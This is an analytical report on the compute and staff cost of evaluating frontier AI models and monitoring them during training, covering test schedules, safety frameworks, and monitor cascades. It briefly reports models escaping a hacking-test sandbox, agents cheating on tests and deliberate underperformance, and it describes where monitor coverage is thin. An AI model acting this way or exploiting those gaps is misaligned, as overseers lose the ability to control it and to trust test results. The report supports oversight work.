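With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, whereas the 20,000 GPU-hours in the table would cost $40,000. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, paid less than $1 per attempt for easy challenges and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

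In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but expects thorough testing of new models to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Evaluators of frontier models benefit little from the falling price because they are always testing the newest abilities.

### Grading, environments and staff time

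Grading can cost more than the attempts themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), developed at OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour attempt with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost about $400 per paper, or about $8,000 for all 20. A second model then graded the work against 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. It judged each criterion separately and reread the paper and the most relevant files each time, which took about 50 million input tokens per paper, or 120,000 per criterion.

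Grading with the small model o3-mini cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all. Grading with o1 would have cost $830 per paper, or $16,600, twice the cost of the attempts. o1 agreed with human graders only slightly better, scoring 0.84 out of 1 compared with 0.83 for o3-mini. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper. *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models infer people's interests, needs about 760 H100-hours for grading, a third of what the example suite needs for all its attempts.

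In other tests, the environment is the main expense. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 online machine-learning competitions into tasks for agents. OpenAI's instructions for the benchmark recommend 24 hours per attempt, with an A10 GPU (a smaller chip than the H100) and 36 processor cores. One attempt at every competition therefore takes 1,800 A10-hours, however few tokens the agent uses. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates the cost at $2,700 for the GPUs, or about $5,500 including o1-preview's tokens.

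The imbalance between experiment and token costs was even greater when METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a budget based on tokens alone would have covered less than a third of the bill. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to four machines full of H100s.

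Elicitation by fine-tuning takes about 6P FLOP per training token. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens, a hypothetical amount, would take 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 15% as much as the test. At 40% utilisation it would take about 42 GPU-hours, or 2% as many as the test. Small jobs rarely use chips that well, but the fine-tuning itself still takes few GPU-hours. Finding a method that works takes more GPU time, because evaluators have to test the model again after each change. To limit this retesting, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the main test.

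That main test consists of about 1,000 runs, six for each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs should take about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and several people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

Staff time can easily cost more than the computation. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used to value expert labour in its study of training speed, a 40-hour week costs $6,000, more than the chip time for the whole example suite. Building a test costs even more. Each list of PaperBench criteria took an expert several full days. At five days per paper and the same hourly rate, the 20 lists would cost $120,000, about 13 times as much as one run of the test, but the developer pays this only once and can reuse the lists for every later model.

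### Repeating each test

HAL's $40,000 paid for a single run of most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. One run is weak evidence, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% in single runs to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

Running everything eight times would raise HAL's bill to about $320,000. PaperBench, which Hugging Face prices at $9,500 per run including GPUs, would cost $76,000. Only the cost of running and grading rises eightfold. With the estimated $120,000 for writing PaperBench's criteria, the total would rise from about $130,000 to $196,000, an increase of only about half.

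Repeating an evaluation takes less compute when the answers are short. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports 80 attempts by each of 20 models at 120 questions from mathematics competitions. These 192,000 attempts took 7,445 GPU-hours and produced 2.96 billion tokens. At the same speed, the example suite would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the estimate of 2,250. The models and probably the chips differ from those in the example, but the gap suggests that assuming 5% utilisation isn't pessimistic.

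The number of attempts a developer needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts give a 1% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Making 3,000 attempts at all 10,000 tasks would take 300 times as much compute as the base suite, or 2% of the FLOP and 16% of the GPU-hours used in training. If the developer knows which 20 tasks are most likely to provoke the behaviour, making 3,000 attempts at each takes only 60,000 attempts in total, fewer than in the base suite.

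### Shrinking the suite

Many test suites contain more questions than their users need. HELM, a collection of question sets from Stanford University, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a cheaper version, Flash-HELM. Each model first answers a small sample of questions, and only the models that do well go on to larger samples, since it rarely matters whether a weak model ranks 27th or 31st. This cut the computation by a factor of up to 200 and left the rankings nearly unchanged. Hugging Face puts the reduction for such static question sets at a factor of 100 to 200.

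Agent tests can be shortened much less. They start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each remaining task still requires a long attempt. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task's value for telling agents apart is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of agents that solve it. This value is highest when half of them succeed and zero when all or none do. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which cut the cost of testing by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face rounds this to a factor of 2 to 3.5.

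A correlation of 1 would mean that the short test ranked agents exactly as the full one did. The correlation never fell below 0.87 with Ndzomga's filter, but it fell as low as 0.54 with random selections of the same size. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research in which random selection performed well, particularly for systems that nobody had tested before. This is consistent with Ndzomga's results, since the random selections there also did well on average, but a developer uses only one selection, and it may be a bad one. The filter requires running five to ten agents on the full test before anyone knows which tasks to keep.

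Hugging Face says there is no general way to cut the cost of tests in which the agent trains models. PaperBench has a cheaper version that checks the agent's code without running it. That version halves the cost of the agent's attempts and reduces grading to $10 per paper, but o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48.

Another approach is to shorten the attempts. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting whether it would have succeeded. This could save a lot on hopeless attempts. But it is risky for tests like AISI's, because some of the most important successes came after more than 10 million tokens, and a wrong prediction would hide them.

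### What a ranking can miss

These methods aim to preserve the models' ranking, but a safety decision usually depends on whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold. If every new model becomes better at hacking, all of them can cross the threshold while their ranking stays the same. Ndzomga found that small sets of tasks predicted agents' actual scores much less reliably than their ranks, and advises against the filter when someone needs to know a model's absolute capability.

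Rare behaviour is even easier to miss when an evaluation is shortened. If the example model does something dangerous on 20 of the 10,000 tasks, those tasks can change its average score by at most 0.2 percentage points, so removing them would hardly affect its rank. A random selection of 100 tasks has only an 18% chance of including any of the 20.

Ndzomga's filter drops any task that fewer than 30% of earlier agents solved, because such tasks add more noise than information to a ranking. But a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first on these tasks, so the filtered suite might include none of the tasks that would reveal it. A random third of the suite, which is about the same size, would almost certainly include some.

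A developer can avoid this by shrinking only the tests it uses for comparisons and keeping every task that tests for severe harm, but the savings may then be small. If it runs both the 10,000 short tasks and the 71 long ones from the table, cutting the short tasks to 100 reduces total GPU-hours by only about 10%.

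## How often models are tested during training, and what the schedule costs

A test that is cheap to run once can become expensive when the developer repeats it throughout training. The evaluation cadence is the rule that says when to test. If the developer runs k tests of n tokens each during a run with D training tokens, the tests' share of the training FLOP is

k · n · 2P / (6 · P · D) = k · n / (3 · D)

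The number of parameters, P, cancels out because testing and training compute are both proportional to it. In the worked example, one run of the 10,000-task suite uses 2 billion tokens and training uses 10 trillion, so fifty runs use 0.33% as many FLOP as training. At the same utilisation rates as before, they use about 2.7% as many GPU-hours as training, which is 112,500 GPU-hours, or $225,000 at $2 an hour.

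### Ways to set the schedule

The simplest rule is to test the model each time it has trained on a set number of tokens. Fifty tests would be 200 billion tokens apart, or 43 hours apart if the run lasts 90 days. Many of them come early and show little, because a model in the middle of pretraining continues text but doesn't yet follow instructions well. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. The developer can fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, which adds little to the GPU-hours.

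Tests this frequent have to be almost fully automated. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can compare models on benchmarks within days, but that closer assessments with manual tests and expert review take a few days to a couple of weeks. If each assessment took two weeks and a new one started every 43 hours, about eight would be running at any time.

Another rule schedules a test each time effective compute grows by a set multiple. Effective compute is training FLOP adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, each FLOP counts as two. The reasoning is that a model's ability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute grows by the same multiple, so the tests should be roughly evenly spaced in ability.

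Suppose the developer of the example model tests at 10²³ FLOP, after each fourfold increase in training compute, and at the end of the run. The four tests come at 10²³, 4 × 10²³, 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and together use 0.03% of the training FLOP. In a 90-day run, the first three fall within the first 24 days. The developer then doesn't test again until the run ends 66 days later, a gap that covers 73% of the run.

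Compute grows by a factor of 3.75 over that final stretch, no more than over the others, but the stretch is by far the longest in days and comes when the model is most capable. How much this matters depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum argues that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide deployment, so developers can deal with it closer to release. But a model that acts on its own, deceives its testers or has abilities that would attract sophisticated thieves can be dangerous while it is still training.

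The length of the final gap is partly luck. If better methods doubled the value of each FLOP, the same run would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. The developer would then run a fifth test about halfway through, shrinking the final gap to 47%. The table compares several schedules for the example model, without adjusting for better methods. Each compute-multiple schedule starts at 10²³ FLOP and includes a test at the end.

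| Schedule | Tests | Share of training FLOP | Share of training GPU-hours | Longest part of the run without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2% of the run | 50 | 0.33% | 2.7% | 2% |
| Every 10% of the run | 10 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Each twofold rise in compute | 7 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 47% |
| Each fourfold rise | 4 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 73% |
| Each sixfold rise | 4 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Every 30 days | 3 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 33% |
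| At the end only | 1 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 100% |

The sixfold rule happens to leave a shorter gap than the fourfold rule because one of its tests falls at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten evenly spaced tests leave a much shorter gap than any of the compute-multiple rules and cost only $45,000.

A calendar rule is easier for outsiders to check, because nobody has to estimate how much methods have improved. It also catches gains that need no training, such as a better scaffold. But under such a rule, a developer that doubles its cluster size does twice as much training between tests.

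Developers can also test at stage boundaries, such as the end of pretraining or of reinforcement learning. They usually stop there anyway to choose a checkpoint, so the tests cause few extra halts. But a single stage can last for weeks. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and a rule based only on stage boundaries would have required no test during that time.

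The last option is to track a cheap indicator and run the full test when it moves. Ettinger and colleagues built one such indicator to compare small experimental models, which score no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tasks. Instead of asking the model to write an answer, they measured how probable it found the correct one:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

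A lower figure means that the model is closer to producing the answer on its own. The model only has to read the question and answer, which takes much less compute than generating a long attempt. For a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each, one measurement of the example model takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1/400 of the full test. A thousand measurements would take 0.02% of the training FLOP and, if reading used the chips as efficiently as training does, the same share of GPU-hours.

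The Frontier Model Forum describes developers using similar indicators to decide which models need closer testing. An unexpected jump in a score is a reason to investigate, and an unexpectedly low score can be too, since it may mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. But nobody can yet reliably predict a model's real-world abilities from a benchmark score, so a dangerous skill could appear while the indicator moves smoothly.

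These rules work best in combination because tests differ so much in the compute they need. Running the 71 long hacking tasks described earlier fifty times would take up to 24% of the example's training GPU-hours, while running them four times would take up to 1.9%. A developer that measured the low-compute indicator a thousand times, ran the 10,000-task suite fifty times and ran the long tasks four times would use up to 4.6% of those GPU-hours.

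### What the frameworks require

The first safety frameworks tied testing to increases in compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and also every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, set the interval at a twofold rise, and Google DeepMind's, published in May 2024, aimed for a sixfold one.

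Anthropic later loosened its rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable, as shown by either a fourfold rise or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced this trigger with deadlines for published reports.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from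 misalignment or automated research. These reporting deadlines don't determine how often Anthropic tests a model during training, and a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the timing of tests on both the stage of development and indicators of capability. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. When a post-training run ends, it checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. If the change is large enough, it does another full assessment before releasing the new version externally. It also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can cross that level between two assessments.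 It sets no fixed interval between tests, but says it may test more often if progress makes that safety margin too small.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its main requirements on what a model can do. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI therefore has to know before training ends whether a model is approaching the Critical level. When it introduced this version, the company said it would use scalable evaluations to test more often, because advances in reasoning sometimes improve models without a major new training run. A rule that schedules tests by compute multiples can miss such gains unless the developer can convert them into effective compute.

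OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* tells regulators only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which allows tests during training but doesn't commit the company to any number of them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also lets signatories choose the trigger points for lighter tests, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They complete the full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

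None of these documents fixes the number of tests in a training run, so the cost of testing can't be worked out from them. Either one test or fifty could comply, and in the worked example one test takes 0.05% of the training GPU-hours and fifty take 2.7%. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". As a partial remedy for the lack of a fixed number, Belfield (2025) proposes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that companies disclose, before a large run, its expected dates and compute, how they will monitor capabilities during it, and how much time and support testers will have.

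### Separate chips or a halted run

A checkpoint is a copy of the model, so the developer can test it while training continues. The example model trains on about 1,950 chips for 90 days. Another 52 chips running continuously could finish each of the fifty tests in 43 hours, which is when the next checkpoint is due. This would add 2.7% to the GPU-hours without lengthening the run.

However, each result arrives 43 hours late. If a result is alarming and the developer goes back to the tested checkpoint, it loses the training done in the meantime, about 84,000 GPU-hours or $168,000. A larger pool of test chips would shorten the delay, but most of the pool would be idle between tests unless other teams could use it.

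A developer may instead halt training, either because it has no spare chips or because it doesn't want to continue without the result. Halting 50 times for an hour each takes up 2.3% of the run's 2,160 hours, or 97,500 GPU-hours, which costs $195,000. If the cluster sits idle while separate chips run the tests, the developer pays for both, and the total overhead is 5%.

If the halted cluster runs the tests itself, the developer should count the lost hours and the testing hours only once, because they are the same hours. Spread over all 1,950 chips, each test would take about 1 hour and 9 minutes, so fifty tests would again come to 2.7%. Loading the test software and restarting training would add to this. At a hypothetical half hour per halt, the total would be 3.8%.

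These figures assume that the work divides evenly among the chips. The short suite's 100,000 attempts can run in parallel, but a single long attempt can't be split up, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per second, an attempt that generates a million tokens lasts almost three hours, however many chips are free. Fifty halts of that length would take up 6.4% of cluster time. If a developer stopped the whole cluster while 64 chips ran the short suite, each halt would last 35 hours, and fifty halts would take 73 days.

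A worrying result can stop a run for much longer than a scheduled test does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the security of its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

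Two idle weeks on the example cluster would amount to 655,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million. That is 16% of the run and almost seven times the cost of the fifty one-hour halts. OpenAI's actual cost is unknown. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it may have used some of the waiting chips for other work, which would make the cost lower than an estimate based on idle chips.

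### What repeated testing has cost in practice

The best measurements come from developers of small open models. Most of their tests measured model performance, and none of the cost figures is for safety tests alone.

The most detailed account covers Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs of 3,534 training runs that Kyutai shared. It measures compute in GPU-hours and excludes the text model on which Moshi is built.

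Training took 90% of the GPU-hours, validation 2.8% and evaluation 7.2%. Validation meant periodically running the model on data held back from training, to track its progress and detect overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. Evaluation was also periodic, and involved running the model on the test set, saving its outputs and calculating further scores, sometimes using other models. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to producing samples for people to judge.

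Validation and evaluation together used more than 35 GPU-years, or about 307,000 GPU-hours. They added 11% to the compute used for training, about four times the 2.7% for fifty tests in the worked example. López-Rauhut and colleagues question whether so much evaluation is necessary on top of validation, since Kyutai ran the evaluations in case someone later needed a closer look.

A separate breakdown sorts the compute by the purpose of each run. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, the final training runs less than 4%, and ablations and safety analyses the remaining 11%. An ablation removes or changes one part of a model and retrains the model to see what that part contributed, so it can use a lot of compute without testing safety. The logs don't show how the 11% divides between ablations and safety analyses. The 11% also can't be added to the 7.2% for evaluation,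 because an ablation run includes its own training, validation and evaluation.

The two breakdowns suggest that Kyutai spent more GPU-hours evaluating models than training the final ones. This is possible because it evaluated models in its experiments as well as in the final runs. A frontier developer's split might be very different. Moshi was a new kind of model that needed a lot of experimentation, and the main model took about 40 times as much compute in total as its final training did. For the more conventional text model, the ratio was about 6.5.

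Olmo 3 shows how testing takes up more of the schedule in the later stages. In the round of fine-tuning described earlier, about 12 hours of evaluation, merging and checkpoint confirmation followed 36 hours of training. Ettinger and colleagues used the 36 hours to try four learning rates, which control how much each batch changes the parameters, on 256 GPUs each. If all 1,024 GPUs stayed reserved for the next 12 hours, that period used about 12,300 GPU-hours, which cost about $25,000. The evaluation alone cost less, but its share is unknown.

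Pretraining had taken more than 44 days, so the same 12 hours would have been about 1% of it. Ettinger and colleagues say that evaluation uses a larger proportion of compute after pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. This pattern probably holds for frontier reasoning models, which also write long answers, although the percentages may differ. Technical instability also delayed the team, taking up at least a day of its five-day reinforcement learning run, more than the 12-hour checking period.

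The Pythia models from EleutherAI, a research group, are an extreme case. The group released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in all, so that researchers could study how models change during training. Hugging Face cites a warning from the Flash-HELM researchers, who developed the shortened test suite described earlier, that evaluation costs "may even surpass those of pretraining" when someone tests every checkpoint.

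The formula k · n / (3 · D) shows when this could happen. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens. Testing 154 checkpoints with 2 billion tokens each, as in the worked example, would take 34% as many FLOP as pretraining. If testing ran at an eighth of pretraining's utilisation, it would take 2.7 times as many GPU-hours. The warning is therefore plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and standard tests for models like these consist mostly of short questions and may use far fewer tokens.

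Frontier developers train on far more data, so the same tests make up a smaller share of the total. In the example run of 10 trillion tokens, testing 154 checkpoints with the short suite would take 1% of the training FLOP and 8% of the GPU-hours. Longer safety tests can offset this. Running the 71 long hacking tasks at each of those checkpoints would take up to 73% as many GPU-hours as training the model.

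## The cost of monitoring a training run

Monitoring checks what the model does in the hours between tests, each of which examines a single checkpoint. Most monitoring takes place during reinforcement learning and when the developer itself uses AI agents for research. Pretraining is the largest run, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of monitoring because the model only predicts existing text and has no behaviour of its own to watch.

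### What monitors read

A rollout in reinforcement learning can contain the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its final answer, and its use of tools such as a web browser or a command line. A monitor can read any of these, as well as activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as the model processes a token. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), monitors can use actions or activations, but the company has so far also relied on written reasoning.

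Research agents leave the same kinds of record, but over much longer periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, when used internally, failed in ways earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to it and added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's steps. Such a monitor has to read far more text at once than one that checks single messages.

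Developers use several kinds of checks because the thorough ones are too expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the record, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the cases that remain. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of activations, that estimates whether something suspicious is happening.

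Human reviewers see only a tiny part of the monitored traffic. OpenAI's earlier system for monitoring internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one for every 10,000 trajectories, set off moderate alerts that went to human teams, and OpenAI's own red-teaming caused many of those alerts. Assuming half an hour per case and $150 an hour, reviewing them would cost $75,000. At the same rate, having people read 10 million trajectories for five minutes each would cost $125 million.

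### The cost formula

When a second model does the monitoring, its cost relative to the cost of generating the rollouts is

overhead on generation = s · (M / P) · t

Here s is the share of generated tokens that the monitor checks, t is the number of tokens it reads for each token it checks, and M and P are the numbers of parameters in the monitor and the model. The formula compares the monitor's 2M FLOP per token read with the model's 2P FLOP per token generated.

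A monitor that reads every token once adds 10% to the FLOP for generation if it is one tenth the model's size, and 100% if it is the same size. For a model with P parameters, generation takes 2P FLOP per token. Reinforcement learning also trains on the rollouts, which takes another 6P per token and brings the total to 8P. The small monitor therefore adds 2.5% to the FLOP for the whole stage, and the large one adds 25%.

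These percentages assume that the developer trains once on every rollout. If it discards three out of four, the stage takes only 3.5P per generated token, but the monitor still has to read every rollout. The small monitor then adds 5.7% and the large one 57%.

Suppose the example model, with 10¹¹ active parameters, goes through a reinforcement learning stage after pretraining. It generates 50 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 500 billion tokens, and trains on all of them. Generation takes 10²³ FLOP and training 3 × 10²³. With generation at 5% utilisation and training at 40%, as before, the stage takes about 772,000 GPU-hours, 562,000 of them for generation, and costs $1.5 million.

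The table shows what different monitors would add. It assumes that the monitors only read, and that they reach 40% utilisation because they can process a finished rollout all at once.

| Monitor | Share of generation FLOP | Share of stage FLOP | GPU-hours | Share of stage GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth the model's size, reads everything once | 10% | 2.5% | 7,000 | 0.9% |
| Equal size, reads everything once | 100% | 25% | 70,000 | 9% |
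| Equal size, reads a random 5% | 5% | 1.25% | 3,500 | 0.5% |
| One hundredth the size reads everything, equal size reads the 5% it flags | 6% | 1.5% | 4,200 | 0.5% |
| One tenth the size, rereads the whole history at each of 100 steps | 500% | 125% | 350,000 | 45% |

Monitoring takes a smaller share of GPU-hours than of FLOP because a monitor mostly reads text. Testing takes a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP because it mostly involves generating text, which is slower. Even the equal-sized monitor would use fewer GPU-hours in this stage than the 112,500 used by the fifty runs of the test suite described earlier.

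That advantage shrinks if the monitor writes at length. Suppose the equal-sized monitor reasons for 1,000 tokens about each 10,000-token rollout before giving a verdict. The reasoning adds only a tenth to the monitor's FLOP, but at 5% utilisation it adds 56,000 GPU-hours and nearly doubles the monitor's cost. A developer can save a lot by having the monitor give a short score and write explanations only for suspicious cases.

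The last row of the table shows how much the monitoring cost depends on t. For the 100-step agent described earlier, a monitor that rereads the history after every step reads about 2.5 million tokens to check 50,000, so t is about 50. Storing intermediate results lowers t to about 1. Text that the agent reads but doesn't write, such as files and web pages, also raises t, although the agent has to process that text too.

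Checking during a rollout can also slow it down. OpenAI's earlier system reviewed actions after they were taken, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version might eventually check them beforehand. If an agent generated 100 tokens per second and waited two seconds for approval at each of the 100 steps, a rollout that would have taken 500 seconds would take 700. The chips can work on other rollouts during the wait, so a rollout that takes 40% longer need not use 40% more GPU-hours.

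In the example, the equal-sized monitor adds 1.6% to the FLOP of pretraining and reinforcement learning combined. It would add 10% only if reinforcement learning took about 40% of the combined total, or a somewhat smaller share if the developer discarded many rollouts. Some developers already run a model over every rollout to grade it. If that model also looks for bad behaviour, part of the extra compute for monitoring is unnecessary.

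### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive monitor

The fourth row of the table describes a cascade, in which a small monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a large one. It costs 6% as much as having the large monitor read everything. Having the large monitor read a random 5% costs about the same but would miss 95% of rare incidents. The number of incidents the cascade misses depends on how well the small monitor selects cases to pass on.

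*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports compute savings from a real cascade, though on customer conversations instead of training rollouts. The first classifier escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing to answer, so it can flag many harmless ones without annoying users. The first stage can therefore use a weaker model that needs less compute. The system was about as robust as a single classifier that examined every exchange, with 5.4 times lower computational overhead.

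That reduction leaves 18.5% of the original cost. A first stage that costs 10% as much as the single classifier and escalates 8.5% of the traffic would give the same total. However, part of the measured saving came from newer models and software improvements. The researchers cut the overhead further with probes on the model's activations.

Probes add little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. If we assume that each layer of the example model outputs 10,000 numbers per token, a linear probe takes about 20,000 FLOP per token. The model takes 2 × 10¹¹, or ten million times as many, so a thousand probes would add 0.01% to the compute used for generation. The probes have to run during generation because storing the activations of a single layer for 500 billion tokens would take about 10 petabytes at two bytes per number.

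### OpenAI's 20%

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". The denominator is the compute that the monitored models use to read and generate text, so it excludes parameter updates, pretraining, and work that the system doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also describes the 20% as an addition to the monitored inference. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives the denominator in its text, but a reader who sees only the headline could mistake the figure for a fifth of all OpenAI's computing.

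OpenAI requires the monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference with tools. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and didn't cover every run that used tools. Including evaluations makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, in which, as Constantin recounts, models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them.

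The figure is an estimate for a system already in use, not a forecast for a planned one. But OpenAI doesn't say how it arrived at the number, and adds that the cost "varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads". It also doesn't give the unit. That matters a great deal, as the example shows if every rollout uses tools and the monitors mainly read:

| Meaning of the 20% | Share of the reinforcement learning stage | Share of pretraining and reinforcement learning combined | Cost |
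|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 5% | 0.3% | $28,000 |
| GPU-hours | 14.5% | 2.3% | $225,000 |

A company describing a burden on its chips seems more likely to mean GPU-hours or money, but the wording also allows FLOP. The unit affects how much checking the 20% allows. In FLOP, it would be enough for a monitor one fifth the model's size to read everything once, while in GPU-hours it would be enough for a monitor of equal size to read everything about 1.6 times, or less if the monitor also wrote out its reasoning.

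The design suggests that most of the cost comes from the later stages. Activation classifiers inspect every token the model generates, which should cost very little, and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use much more compute. The investigators examine tool use, reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs such as data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the later stages do account for most of the cost, the overhead depends heavily on how often the classifiers flag activity. It could fall as the classifiers improve, or rise if OpenAI makes them more sensitive.

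The 20% overhead doesn't include the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The pause happened once, but the overhead applies to every covered rollout from then on. In the example, two idle weeks would waste 655,000 GPU-hours, about six times the 112,000 that monitoring would use even on the higher reading of the 20%. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

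False alarms can add further delays. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can rule out a false positive within another 30 minutes. Stopping all 1,950 chips in the example for two hours would waste 3,900 GPU-hours, more than half of what the small monitor uses in the whole stage. Pausing only the affected rollouts would waste far less.

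Outsiders can't convert the 20% into a share of OpenAI's total compute without knowing how much inference the system covers. If the covered work made up a tenth of the company's compute, for example, monitoring would add 2% to the total. Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the overhead.

### How much agent activity is overseen

Spending on monitoring doesn't show how many runs are covered, because a developer can spend heavily on a few runs or run cheap probes on all of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers measure and report their oversight of AI agents, the share of research done by AI, and the allocation of compute. The oversight measurement concerns Anthropic's ability to see what agents do on its systems and to intervene. The company published a snapshot of its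 own figures and said it expected them to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. It also plans to give independent evaluators inside the company enough access to monitor those figures.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the measurement to delegation. People give work to agents, which hand out dozens of tasks to sub-agents, and the AI systems may end up making the important research decisions.

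When agents delegate, a coverage percentage also depends on what is counted. Suppose a researcher starts one agent, which starts 20 sub-agents, and the monitor reads only the first agent's record. The monitor then covers every session that a person started but fewer than 5% of the agents. The share of tokens covered might be lower still if the sub-agents do most of the work. Tokens are the right denominator for estimating cost, because s in the formula is a share of tokens. The share of risky actions covered would be more informative for judging safety, but someone first has to decide which actions are risky.

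An agent's action may count as overseen if a monitor reads the record the next day, but only a check beforehand can prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring, which reviews records afterwards, to most other forms of internal agent use involving frontier models. Offline checks are easier to fit into a budget because they can wait for idle chips.

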